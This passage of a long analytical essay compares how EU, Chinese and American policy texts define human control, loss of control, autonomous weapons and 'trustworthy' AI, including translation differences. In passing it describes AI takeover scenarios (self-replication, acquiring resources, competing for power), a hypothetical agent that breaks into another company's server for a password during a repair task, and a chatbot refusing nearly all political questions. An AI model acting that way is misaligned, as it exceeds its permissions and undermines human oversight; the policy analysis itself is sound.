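Spanish has a similar problem in the other direction, because *vigilancia* suggests watching more than intervening. Paragraph 1 uses the verb *vigilar*, "to watch over", which also translates "monitor" in paragraph 4. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, calls the whole subject *vigilancia humana* in its guide to the article. The agency may use a different name because it worked from a text dated 13 June 2024, a month before publication in the Official Journal. Despite this wording, the list again requires that people be able to stop the system.

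Some smaller differences are harder to dismiss. The English and German texts require the system to halt "in a safe state", while the French and Spanish texts require it to stop "in a safe manner". A factory robot could brake gently but end up holding a heavy load over someone's head. It would have stopped in a safe manner, but not in a safe state.

The German text of paragraph 5 also includes the word *allein* ("solely"), which the other three versions lack. It bars deployers from acting solely on the basis of an unconfirmed match. Suppose a stadium's cameras match a visitor to a banned fan, and a guard also recognises the visitor's jacket from a description. Under the English, French and Spanish texts, two people must confirm the match before the stadium acts on it. Under the German text, the stadium could argue that it did not rely solely on the match. The adverb could therefore affect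 what a company must do, although the much more noticeable difference in the headings probably does not.

### The glossaries' definitions

The American and Chinese teams in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue also define control differently. The table summarises the American definitions from Brookings and the Chinese ones from Tsinghua CISS's 2024 list and its December 2025 entry on loss of control. For controllability, the Chinese column gives the definition in the national AI vocabulary standard.

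| Term | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| Meaningful human control | Operators make informed, conscious decisions about using weapons, know enough to ensure that their actions are lawful, and have proper training and a well-tested weapon | People confirm critical steps, such as verifying a target and launching a strike |
| Controllability | The ability to understand, regulate and manage a system's decision-making and output | A person or another external agent can intervene in how the system functions |
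| Loss of control | People cannot direct or oversee a system | A system does not operate according to the goals people intended, or people cannot effectively oversee it and intervene |

The Chinese researchers' definition of meaningful human control is stricter about individual strikes than the American team's. A warship's captain might switch a gun to automatic mode so that it can shoot down incoming missiles. If the captain understands the gun, knows what is nearby and has good reason to consider its use lawful, the American conditions could be met before the first shot. The Chinese definition would require someone to confirm the target and the strike, and there may be no time to do so. It is therefore closer to control in the strict sense. But the Chinese researchers present it as their own understanding of a scholarly phrase, so it does not show what the Chinese military would do.

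The Chinese standard's definition of 可控性 ("controllability") centers on intervention. The American list's definition of controllability starts with understanding the system, and the list puts the ability to "disengage or deactivate" a system under a separate term, governability. An American expert who reads "controllable" in a translated Chinese text may therefore think first of explaining a system's decisions, although the Chinese engineer who wrote it meant the ability to interrupt them.

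### What counts as loss of control

Li Qiang, a military law scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, wrote the Chinese entry on loss of control (失控). Li found no established definition of the term as applied to AI in Chinese literature, so the entry starts from ordinary usage, in which 失控 is the opposite of control. Li then draws on Framework 2.0, which describes a scenario where an AI system suddenly becomes more intelligent, acquires resources, copies itself and competes with people for power.

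Li's definition is much broader than that scenario, because a system only has to meet one half of it to count as out of control. If a programming error makes the recruitment software rank the wrong applicants, the software meets the first half because it isn't operating according to the goals people intended, even if the staff can switch it off at once. The American definition wouldn't count this as loss of control, because the staff can still direct and oversee the software. If a Chinese and an American laboratory each reported ten loss-of-control incidents, they might have counted very different things.

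The American team gives misalignment (a system's goals differ from those its developers intended), deception, self-improvement and self-replication as examples of causes. It also lists an "out of control AI-powered military crisis", in which the crisis itself escapes control. Such a crisis can be a technological chain reaction that governments cannot quickly stop, or it can begin when a government uses a military AI system and can no longer tell which actions will escalate the conflict.

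The English text of Li's bilingual entry also departs from the Chinese. Citing Framework 2.0, the Chinese refers to strictly preventing 失控风险 ("loss-of-control risks") that threaten humanity's survival and development. The English has "uncontrolled risks", which could include an unmanaged pandemic or asteroid. Later, the Chinese describes developers regularly testing whether a model might pose a risk of loss of control, but in the English they "will be required" to do so. This makes a recommended practice sound like a planned legal duty, which would be a substantial change if the Framework were binding.

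### Control of an armed group as an analogy

Li suggests borrowing two tests from international law for whether a state is responsible for fighters outside its own army. The International Court of Justice applied the "effective control" test in 1986 to American support for rebels in Nicaragua. The war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia adopted the looser "overall control" test in 1999.

In Li's summary, a state has overall control of an armed group if it finances, trains, equips or supports the group and also helps to organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. Effective control requires proof that the state directly ordered the particular acts in question. Li proposes applying both tests by analogy, with an AI system in place of the armed group.

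The overall control test and the effective control test can lead to opposite conclusions about the same AI agent. For example, a company might train an agent, give it computers and tell it to repair a website. The agent then decides on its own to break into another company's server to get a password. Under the overall control test, the first company probably had control, because it trained and equipped the agent and planned its work. Under the effective control test, it did not, because nobody ordered the break-in.

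The analogy is useful for deciding who should be held responsible for the damage. It works less well as a definition of loss of control, because neither test depends on whether someone could have stopped the agent. A strict effective control test would also classify any agent that chose its own steps as out of control, even one that worked perfectly. A company that wanted to avoid liability would have a reason to prefer this test, since it could say it gave no direct order. Li does not choose between the two tests.

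### Judgment and control in the weapons talks

Diplomats have argued over the same words since 2014 in talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its members decide by consensus. Zhu Rongsheng, Guangyu Qiao-Franco and Su Shi (2023) studied these talks in a Chinese-language report, *致命性自主武器全球治理中"人类控制"的联盟政治* ("The Coalition Politics of 'Human Control' in the Global Governance of Lethal Autonomous Weapons"). They read governments' papers, held 21 interviews with delegates and observed six meetings.

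Zhu and colleagues found that the United States at first used "human judgment" instead of "human control". A Pentagon directive requires autonomous weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". In a 2018 paper for talks on these weapons, American officials wrote that what is "appropriate" varies with the situation, so no single standard fits every weapon. They gave defensive systems such as the Phalanx gun and Patriot missiles as examples of useful autonomy. According to Zhu and colleagues, the United States and other developed countries gradually accepted "human control" as pressure for a ban grew.

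A group of 13 developing countries, including Argentina, Nigeria and the Philippines, wanted a binding treaty. They argued that meaningful human control requires weapons to be predictable, reliable and explainable, and that clear legal rules should ensure this. Zhu and colleagues attribute the split partly to unequal military research, since countries that can't build such weapons have more to gain from a ban. The researchers also mention poorer countries' small delegations and their history as weapons testing sites for great powers.

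Because "human control" is vague, governments with opposing positions could all use it, which helped the talks continue. But their agreement on the phrase showed little about what they would accept. By March 2026, a draft in Geneva combined the rival terms as "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to ThePrint. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that reports on the talks, records one delegation's view that states should ban systems that allow neither that judgment and control nor "meaningful human control".

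### China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons

China explained its position to the convention's expert group in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). The UN issued the paper with the note "English only", and another UN copy of the same English text, China (2022), is headed "Unofficial Translation". The Tsinghua researchers cite a Chinese text of the paper and translate it differently in their 2024 glossary.

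In the paper, China proposes dividing autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which states should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which they should regulate. Acceptable weapons may have a high degree of autonomy as long as they are under human control. The table compares the English version at the UN with Tsinghua's translation of the Chinese.

| | English version at the UN | Tsinghua's translation |
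|---|---|---|
| Human control | Weapons "are always under human control" | Weapons "should always remain under human control" |
| Manner of use | "secure, credible, reliable and manageable" | "safely, credibly, reliably, and controllably" |
| Intervention | People can suspend the weapons at any time | Weapons "allow human intervention at any time" |

The UN version introduces the second and third features, and compliance with humanitarian law, with the words "It means", so all three define human control. In Tsinghua's translation they are requirements in addition to human control, so a weapon might meet them and still not be under human control.

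The Chinese words behind the second row are almost certainly 安全、可信、可靠、可控, which are standard terms in Chinese AI policy. If so, the definition is partly circular, because a weapon is under human control if people can use it in a controllable way. Translating 可控 ("controllable") as "manageable" hides this from English readers.

The ability to suspend a weapon is the only part of the explanation that an inspector could easily test. This ability is a form of oversight, since nobody has to approve a target or a strike. The warship's automatic gun could qualify as long as the captain could switch it off. China's official paper is therefore less demanding than the Tsinghua researchers' definition of meaningful human control, which requires people to confirm the strike.

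### How narrow the ban would be

China supports working towards a treaty to ban weapons that have "all of the five" traits in the next table. The last column gives an example of a change that would take a weapon outside the ban.

| Trait | Meaning | Change that avoids the ban |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | The weapon carries enough explosive or other means to kill | It can only disable vehicles |
| Autonomy | People do not intervene or exercise control at any point in the task | An operator confirms the search area halfway through |
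| Impossible to terminate | Nobody can stop it once it has started | It has a remote off switch |
| Indiscriminate killing | It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets | It attacks only people in a particular uniform |
| Evolution | It learns from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect | Its software stays the same after it leaves the factory |

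The ban would cover only weapons that have all five traits, so a weapon that lacked any one of them would escape it. A drone that hunted soldiers without anyone's approval and could not be recalled would fall outside the ban if its software never changed. Few armies would want a weapon with all five traits, since it might attack their own troops and nobody could stop it. International humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks, so the treaty would add little to existing duties. China writes that the traits should "include but not limited to" these five, but requiring another trait would make the ban narrower.

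The drone would not fit China's description of an acceptable weapon either, because people could not suspend it at any time. It would fall between the two categories, and the paper has no rule for that case. China wants each country to choose its own measures for acceptable weapons, which leaves other countries with no way to check those measures.

American officials define autonomous weapons much more broadly. The Pentagon's definition, which Brookings reproduces, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention, even if an operator can override them. The warship's gun in automatic mode would count. The broader definition does not make American policy stricter, because it is not a proposed ban. But if both governments promised to ban "autonomous weapons" under their own definitions, they would be promising to ban very different things.

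China suggests the convention's protocol on blinding laser weapons as a model. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) uses the same example to show that states can ban a weapon before its use becomes widespread. Zhu and colleagues do not expect the protocol to lead to a full ban on autonomous weapons, because its scope is limited and it leaves other high-energy lasers available for uses such as attacking satellites. The protocol is still a good model for the narrow ban that China proposes.

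### Later Chinese papers

In April 2025 China sent the UN a document on military AI, whose English title is *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2025). The Chinese version calls for 确保由人控制相关武器系统 ("ensuring that people control the relevant weapon systems") and for keeping people ultimately responsible. The wording on control is clearer than 可控 ("controllable") because it specifies who controls what, but it doesn't define which weapons are "relevant" or what control involves.

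In a paper that China submitted to the convention's members that November, the Chinese text describes the convention as an important platform for 规范 ("regulating") military uses of the technology behind autonomous weapons. The English version, *Working paper* (2025), describes it as a platform for "exploring and agreeing on possible recommendations". Regulation could mean binding rules, whereas recommendations need not lead to any. The English may follow diplomats' established wording for the expert group's work. In either case, the sentence describes the convention and does not oblige China to do anything, so the difference affects only the impression of China's position.

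The English version of the November paper does not mention human control over weapons. China encourages countries to "enhance their control capacities", but the phrase refers to managing conventional weapons in general.

### The nuclear understanding

In November 2024 Xi Jinping and President Biden reached an understanding on AI and nuclear weapons when they met in Lima. The White House's summary refers to maintaining "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's official summary matches it closely, since its wording, 由人类控制核武器使用的决定, also gives people control over the decision.

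The wording changes in later retellings. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua, writing in the collection by Xiao and colleagues, describes the principle as ensuring that nuclear weapons are "always under human control". Taken literally, this covers far more than the official wording, because it requires control of the weapons themselves and not only of the decision to use them. If a president personally orders a missile launch, a human has controlled the decision, as the official wording requires. But nobody can call the missile back, so the weapon is no longer under human control.

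Neither wording clearly rules out AI in the systems that inform the decision. If software analyses radar data and warns a president that an attack is under way, the president still decides, but may have only minutes to question the warning. Sun considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command and communications unrealistic, and suggests that the two countries instead break the process into steps and look for acceptable red lines at each one. They could also ask Britain, France and Russia to adopt the principle, and later extend it to other strategic weapons.

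The understanding is more specific than most statements about human control because it identifies one decision that people must make. But it provides for no inspections or agreed tests, and both governments keep the relevant systems secret. Another country could tell if either leader renounced the principle, but it would have no way to tell whether machines had started making the decision in practice.

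### Geneva and London, November 2026

In September 2026 the convention's expert group agreed on elements of an instrument on autonomous weapons "without prejudging its nature", according to a chair's remarks to delegates (United Nations, 2026). In diplomatic English, an "instrument" can be a treaty or a non-binding text, so the experts could agree on its contents even if they disagreed about whether it would be binding.

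The convention's members faced that question in Geneva two months later. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that the 128 parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. On 21 November, they decided "to elaborate by consensus" an instrument that might not be legally binding. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, adds that seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had wanted a binding treaty within a year. Experts now have two years to draft the text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

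Agence France-Presse reported that the decision opened a path to an agreement, in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026), while the Associated Press emphasised the lack of a firm commitment, in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Both descriptions are fair. The countries committed to drafting something, and anyone can check in two years whether they have, but they did not commit to keeping any weapon under human control.

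On 30 November Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office (2026) published the appeal as *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. Burnham warned that AI might soon start improving itself without human direction. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses.

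The appeal is for human control, but the planned compact is about human oversight. If an AI system designs its own successor while staff read daily summaries and can halt the work, the company has human oversight. The staff would have control in the strict sense only if they decided which changes the system makes. The compact has no text yet, and its drafters will have to choose whether they want companies to guarantee oversight or control.

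## Trustworthy: what each system means by it

A trustworthy system is one that deserves trust, whether or not people trust it. Patients may follow an untrustworthy chatbot's medical advice because it writes confidently, while doctors may ignore a trustworthy, well-tested diagnostic program because they dislike using it.

Trust is an attitude, so a survey can measure it, but finding out whether a system is trustworthy requires examining the system. *The terminology of AI regulation* (Coleman, Baldridge and Demanuele) adopts a 2004 definition of trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Policy texts often mix trust with trustworthiness. *Trustworthy AI framework and best practices* (Wang, 2023), a presentation from the Chinese think tank CAICT, begins with "AI trust issues" such as bad publicity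 about self-driving cars and a team that unlocked 19 phones with specially made glasses. Better publicity might restore people's trust without making the phones more secure.

### Which word means what

可信 (kěxìn), the usual Chinese word in AI policy, can mean either "trusted" or "deserving trust", although Chinese and English both have separate words for the two.

| Term | Literal meaning | Usual sense |
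|---|---|---|
| 可信 | Can be believed or trusted | Deserving trust, being believable, or (in computing) "trusted" |
| 可信赖 | Can be trusted and relied on | Deserving trust |
| 值得信赖 | Worth trusting and relying on | Deserving trust, stated most explicitly |
| 受信任 | Receiving trust | Being trusted |
| Trusted | | Being trusted |
| Credible | | Being believable |
| Trustworthy | | Deserving trust |

In computer security, "trusted" and "trustworthy" have different meanings. Ross Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering* describes a trusted component as one whose failure can break the system's security, and a trustworthy component as one that will not fail. A guard who has the keys to a vault and sells copies is trusted but not trustworthy. Chinese engineers translate "trusted computing" as 可信计算, so a translator who always wrote "trustworthy" for 可信 would mistranslate this established technical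 term.

"Credible" is a good translation of 可信 in Xi Jinping's 2021 call for a 可信 image of China, because people can believe or disbelieve an image. The English version of China's 2022 paper on autonomous weapons also uses "credible", but the word suits weapons badly. English speakers usually call a weapon credible when an enemy takes it seriously, as in "credible deterrent", whether or not its own operators can depend on it.

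The AI Act's German and French versions use *vertrauenswürdig* and *digne de confiance*, both literally "worthy of trust". The Spanish version uses *fiable*, which is also the ordinary word for "reliable", so the aim sounds more technical.

### The EU's guidelines and the AI Act

The *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), written by expert advisers the European Commission appointed in 2018, state that trustworthy AI must be lawful, ethical and robust. Robustness is both technical and social, because a system built with good intentions can still do harm. The guidelines cover ethics and robustness but not legal compliance. They set out seven requirements, and lawmakers later turned parts of most of them into duties for high-risk systems.

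| Requirement in the 2019 guidelines | Related duties for high-risk systems | Mostly left to other laws or voluntary codes |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Human oversight (Article 14) | Supporting people's autonomy more generally |
| Technical robustness and safety | Risk management, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity (Articles 9 and 15) | The same qualities in systems that are not high-risk |
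| Privacy and data governance | Quality and management of data (Article 10) | Privacy, under data-protection law |
| Transparency | Logs and instructions for use (Articles 12 and 13) | Openness about a company's business model |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Checks for bias in data (Article 10) | Diverse design teams |
| Societal and environmental well-being | Very little | Energy use and effects on society |
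| Accountability | Quality management and record-keeping (Articles 17 and 18) | Most compensation for victims |

No article of the EU AI Act requires a system to be "trustworthy" or defines the word. Article 1 lists promoting the uptake of "human-centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes, and the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), part of the code of practice for general-purpose models, repeats the phrase among its objectives. An authority therefore cannot penalise a company simply for selling untrustworthy AI, though it can penalise one for breaching a specific requirement, such as keeping logs.

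The seven requirements appear in Recital 27, which describes them as non-binding. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted for an article under which everyone covered by the law would "make their best efforts" to follow general principles taken from the guidelines, but the final text omits it. The article would have applied to developers of ordinary chatbots, though an inspector would have struggled to prove that a company had not made its best efforts. Under Article 95, the Commission and member states only encourage these developers to adopt voluntary codes.

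The legal scholars Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt object that the Act confuses trustworthiness with acceptable risk. A program that looks for welfare fraud might meet every requirement in the Act, but people on benefits may still have good reason not to trust it if nobody asked them which mistakes were acceptable. This objection applies to any certificate of trustworthiness, because the certificate records an expert's judgment and the public may want something the expert did not check.

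### The European trustworthiness standards

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC use "trustworthiness" more narrowly than the 2019 experts did. Their planned standard EN 18229, the "AI trustworthiness framework", has one part on logging, transparency and human oversight and another on accuracy and robustness. Separate standards cover risk management, data, bias, cybersecurity and quality management. A company could follow the whole trustworthiness framework without considering its system's effect on the environment or society.

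The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. The two bodies missed that date, and in October 2025 they agreed to skip some of their usual steps to try to have the main standards ready by the end of 2026. A published standard gives companies the presumption of compliance only after the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

### The engineers' definition

ISO/IEC 22989, the international vocabulary standard for AI, defines trustworthiness as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. According to ISO/IEC JTC 1, the joint committee responsible for information technology standards, an advisory group arrived at this wording by collecting existing work on trustworthiness from other committees and experts and looking for what the contributions had in common. ISO/IEC's *Trustworthiness* (2022) defines the term for systems and services in general,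 not only AI.

Verification is the stricter of the definition's two parts. A developer who says "our customers are happy" has not shown that a system is trustworthy, because someone else has to be able to check. But the definition does not specify whose expectations count. A bank may expect a credit-scoring program to predict defaults, while applicants expect it to treat them fairly and a regulator expects it to give reasons. The program could verifiably meet the bank's expectations and fail to meet the other two. ISO's technical report on trustworthiness (2020) excludes levels of trustworthiness from its scope, so a company cannot use the report to claim that its system is, say, 80 percent trustworthy.

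China's vocabulary standard, GB/T 41867-2022, has nearly the same definition under 可信赖, so engineers can translate the term in either direction with little loss of meaning. Policy writers use the word more loosely. Article 12 of China's 2021 ethical norms for AI calls on developers to gradually make systems verifiable, auditable, supervisable, traceable, predictable and 可信赖. "Verifiable" would be redundant if 可信赖 had its technical meaning here.

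The American AI Risk Management Framework has a list instead of a one-line definition. According to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a trustworthy system is:

- valid and reliable
- safe
- secure and resilient
- accountable and transparent
- explainable and interpretable
- privacy-enhanced
- fair, with harmful bias managed

NIST treats validity and reliability as the basis for the other characteristics of trustworthiness, and warns that a system is only as trustworthy as its weakest characteristic. The EU experts' seven requirements include human oversight and the environment, which are not separate items on NIST's list. The EU-U.S. Trade and Technology Council's *EU-U.S. Terminology and Taxonomy for Artificial Intelligence* says it is essential for the two sides to converge in how they define trustworthiness.

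Lists of principles for trustworthy AI tend to look alike. *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* finds an "emerging consensus" on principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight in the EU guidelines, the OECD's framework and the British approach. In China, CAICT and a research institute of the online retailer JD published a white paper on trustworthy AI in 2021, and MacroPolo (2021) found that its definition largely matched international ones. The white paper's five characteristics are "reliable and controllable", transparency, data protection, clear responsibility and inclusiveness. But what a developer has to do under the same heading can vary a lot, even within one country, as the Chinese rules on "controllable and trustworthy" AI show.

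### "Controllable and trustworthy" in Chinese rules

The 2021 ethical norms list 可控可信, "controllable and trustworthy", as one of six basic requirements. Under this requirement, AI deserves trust because people can refuse it or stop it. They must be able to make their own decisions and choose whether to accept an AI service, and they have the right to leave an interaction or halt a system. Everything in the requirement concerns control, and it does not mention accuracy, honesty or testing.

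CSET's *Ethical Norms for New Generation Artificial Intelligence Released* (2021) accurately translates the heading as "Controllability and Trustworthiness", but is less exact about stopping the system. It uses "terminate" for 中止, which means "to suspend" or "to break off". In legal Chinese, "terminate" is usually 终止. A hospital that suspends a program during an investigation can switch it back on afterwards, but may have to find a replacement if it terminates the program. The difference has little practical effect because, as CSET points out, the norms contain no penalties or method of enforcement.

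In March 2026 the industry ministry and nine other government bodies adopted trial measures on ethics reviews for AI, and they made the phrase part of a procedure. The 2026 measures apply to AI research and development in China that may raise ethical risks, for example to human dignity, public order or health. The process works as follows:

1. The person in charge of a project submits a plan, a risk assessment and a promise to follow the rules.
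2. An ethics committee in the organisation, or an outside service centre, decides whether to accept the application and which procedure to use.
3. Under the general procedure, at least five members meet, including specialists in technology, applications, ethics and law.
4. They normally decide within 30 days to approve the project, reject it, or have the applicant revise it and go through review again.
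5. They check approved projects again, generally at least once a year, and can suspend or end them.

可控可信 is one of six subjects reviewers focus on. They consider whether the model or system is robust enough for open environments, extreme situations and interference. They also ask whether users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation, and whether the developers have plans for monitoring and emergencies.

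Under this heading, these criteria add robustness and emergency planning to the 2021 version and drop the right to refuse an AI service. The 2021 text gives rights to "humans" (人类), whereas the 2026 reviewers look at what "users" (使用者) can do. If a company buys software to rank job applicants, its recruiters are the users. An applicant who wants a person to read the application instead has a claim under the 2021 norms, but the 2026 review might not consider it.

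The measures come much closer to a commitment than the norms did, because they specify who must apply, what the reviewers examine and how long the reviewers have. But they set no pass marks, and the committee usually belongs to the organisation that wants to run the project.

### How English versions describe the measures

Most English versions translate 可控可信 well. Xinhua's *China issues guideline for AI ethics governance* (2026) uses "controllability and trustworthiness". Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* (2026) uses the same words in its full translation, but "controllable and reliable" in its summary. A reader of the summary would miss the connection to trustworthy AI. Still, "reliable" is a reasonable description of the criteria, which are about robustness and control.

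Two other wording choices matter more. Xinhua calls the document a "guideline", as does *Guideline Released for Trustworthy AI* (Yao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily. The Chinese title uses 办法, which translators of Chinese law normally render as "measures". Under Article 32, the authorities investigate violations and impose penalties using existing laws, including the Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law. A foreign company that relied on the word "guideline" might conclude that it could ignore the document. Yao's headline also presents trustworthy AI as the subject of the whole document, but it is only part of one of the six criteria.

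Geopolitechs's unofficial translation keeps "measures" but changes one of the committee's possible decisions. It translates 修改后再审 ("review again after revision") as "approval after modification". The Chinese rule lets the committee reject a project even after the developers have revised it, but developers reading the English might expect to start work as soon as they had made the changes.

### Framework 2.0's principles for trustworthy AI

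An appendix to Framework 2.0 sets out "Fundamental Principles for Trustworthy AI", and human control again comes first. According to the English text that Sheehan and Singer quote, developers should establish a human control system at critical stages so that people "retain the final decision-making authority". The main text adds a matching principle, which Lin (2025) summarises in *AI Guideline for Global Collaboration, Risk Management* as trustworthy applications that avoid uncontrollable risks to human survival and development.

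Jiang (2025), in *Framework seeks to keep AI in line*, writes that the appendix "mandates ultimate human control and value alignment". "Mandates" is too strong for a non-binding text. "Value alignment" is also ambiguous. Technical researchers usually mean alignment with the intentions of developers or users, but a Chinese regulator could reasonably include the "socialist core values" that companies already test for. Two laboratories could therefore train their models to give opposite answers and both report successful value alignment.

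The word also describes different things within the same project. The goal in the official announcement of Framework 2.0, as translated by Geopolitechs, is a "safe, trustworthy, and controllable" ecosystem for developing AI. An ecosystem includes companies, laws and suppliers, so it might be trustworthy even if some of its models were not. Hong Yanqing, a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology whom Jiang quotes, presents trustworthy AI as an international "consensus concept" to which China is responding. There is international consensus on the phrase, but the Chinese texts emphasize ultimate human control more than NIST's list does.

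### The two glossary entries

The American and Chinese teams in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue both define "trustworthy AI", and both include values as well as engineering.

| | American entry | Chinese entry |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Systems align with "core values in society" and minimise harm | AI increases human well-being, protects "social security" and respects people's rights and interests |
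| Basis for trust | People can justifiably rely on the service | People can review, monitor and trace the technology, and it always stays under human control |
| Trust as a feeling | A psychological process that nobody can yet measure | Not discussed separately |
| Limits on transparency | None stated | Transparency must not harm national interests or those of stakeholders |

The Brookings list draws the clearest distinction between trust as justified reliance, an idea it takes from computer engineering, and trust as a user's decision. The American experts admit that defining trustworthiness in a testable way "remains a work in progress".

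"Social security" in the Tsinghua CISS list will puzzle English readers, who associate the phrase with pensions and benefits (社会保障 in Chinese). It almost certainly translates 社会安全, the safety or security of society, because the entry's first sentence closely follows the official English version of China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, which uses "ensuring social security" for 保障社会安全. China's 2019 governance principles for AI contain the same Chinese phrase. "Public safety" or "the security of society" would have been clearer, though "public safety" suggests accidents and crime, while "the security of society" could also include political stability.

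Suppose a model accurately answers a question about a local protest, and officials believe the answer could cause unrest. Under the American entry, the model's accuracy is a reason to rely on it, but under the Chinese entry, the answer's effect on society could count against it. A company could also use the limit on transparency to withhold an explanation of why its model avoids a subject, by arguing that the explanation would harm national interests.

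The entries also overlap. The Chinese team defines reliability as working consistently towards intended goals under various conditions, with some resistance to attack and a fallback for severe problems. An American engineer could accept this definition as written. The American entry has a section on human judgment, but it covers only autonomous weapons, while the Chinese entry's section on controllability covers research, development and use.

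### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who served on the EU's expert group, called "trustworthy AI" conceptual nonsense in a 2019 newspaper essay. Metzinger argued that only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy, and that the phrase is a story that helps industry sell its products.

The argument depends on a distinction between trust and reliance that the philosopher Annette Baier made well known. Someone whose shelf collapses is disappointed, but someone whose friend breaks a promise feels betrayed, because the friend understood the promise and chose to break it. A machine makes no such choice, so on this view people can rely on it but cannot trust it. One definition of *trustworthiness* in NIST's security glossary fits this usage because it describes an attribute of "a person or enterprise".

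One reply is that the policy term requires only that people have good grounds for relying on a system, not that the machine has intentions. The ISO/IEC definition and the American glossary entry both use the term this way, and Metzinger's argument does not refute that usage. The EU experts also wrote that trust in AI concerns the people and processes around a system as well as the technology. Similarly, a bridge with good engineers, honest inspectors and a responsible owner deserves drivers' confidence even though the bridge itself has no intentions.

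Coleman and colleagues offer a different reply, based on how people behave. They argue that because chatbots answer fluently and in ways that resemble human conversation, users' acceptance of their answers can "perhaps" be described as trust. This is convincing as psychology, but it doesn't answer Metzinger. People who treat a chatbot like a friend do trust it, but it may still be incapable of deserving that trust. If anything, this supports Metzinger's complaint, because the label "trustworthy" could encourage this attitude and lead people to rely on answers they ought to check.

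The better reply is that "trustworthy" means only that people are justified in relying on a system. On that reading, a policy text should specify what people can rely on the system to do and who is responsible when it fails. The binding parts of the AI Act do this by placing duties on providers and deployers. The 2021 Chinese norms make humans ultimately responsible for AI but do not specify which humans.

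### A chatbot that refuses political questions

Suppose a company releases a general-purpose chatbot that politely refuses 998 out of 1,000 political questions, however users phrase them, but answers other questions well. Whether the chatbot is trustworthy depends on the definition.

| Sense of "trustworthy" | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Users trust it | Only a survey can tell |
| ISO/IEC 22989 and GB/T 41867 | Yes for a school that wants no politics in class; no for a voter who expects answers |
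| NIST's list | Depends on its stated purpose, and on whether it treats political groups alike |
| EU experts' guidelines | Doubtful if the company hides the policy or applies it to only one party |
| AI Act | No general test; the company must tell users that they are dealing with a machine |
| American glossary entry | Yes, if people know what they can rely on it for |
| Chinese glossary entry | Probably, if refusing protects social 安全 and people keep control |
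| 2021 Chinese norms | Yes, if users can leave or halt it at any time |
| 2026 Chinese ethics review | Probably, since the refusals withstand rephrasing, but reviewers must also look at users' control |
| Framework 2.0's principles | Depends on whose values "value alignment" refers to |

Refusing reliably counts in the chatbot's favour only if it is supposed to refuse. If the company sold the same model as a history tutor, every refusal to discuss a revolution would be a failure, and refusing more consistently would make it a worse tutor.

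In China, the chatbot would probably fail the refusal test in the 2025 standard for generative AI if it refused every question about the country's political system and history. That rule does not use the word "trustworthy". The chatbot could satisfy an ethics committee that it was 可控可信 (controllable and trustworthy) and still fail a test of 安全 (safety or security).

The ethics review might add little for a public chatbot. China Electronics News lists algorithms that can mobilise public opinion among the projects that need a second review by outside experts. But under Article 26 of the 2026 measures, developers may skip that review if their service already goes through filing or a similar procedure that covers ethical requirements. The outcome could then depend mainly on the officials who handle the filing.

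## Reliable: a word that also stands for "secure"

Under ISO/IEC 22989, a system is reliable if it consistently behaves as intended and produces the intended results. 可靠 (kěkào), the usual Chinese word for "reliable", normally means the same thing. But in the Chinese version of a UN resolution on AI, it appears where the English has "secure". A Chinese reader may therefore expect dependable performance where an English reader expects protection against attack.

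### Failures and attacks

Reliability is a matter of probability. If a part fails at a constant average rate λ, the chance that it still works after time t is:

R(t) = e^(−λt)

A sensor that fails on average once in 10,000 hours has about a 90 percent chance (e^(−0.1)) of lasting 1,000 hours. Engineers can estimate the rate by running many sensors and counting the failures, because the failures happen at random.

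A reliable system is not always secure. A face-recognition lock that makes the right decision for 999 of every 1,000 people is fairly reliable in ordinary use, but a burglar who learns what causes the errors can cause one every time. A thief can also copy patient records from a hospital's diagnostic program without changing any diagnosis. Conversely, a program on a computer with no network connection may be hard to attack and still crash every week.

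The AI Act treats these problems separately. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in all three respects. Robustness means coping with errors and faults, for example by having a backup. The engineering sense of reliability is divided among accuracy, robustness and consistency, so a provider that measured only how often its system failed in normal use would not have addressed cybersecurity. The word "reliability" is rare in the Act and often describes something else, such as evidence in a criminal case.

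### "Safe, secure and trustworthy" at the UN

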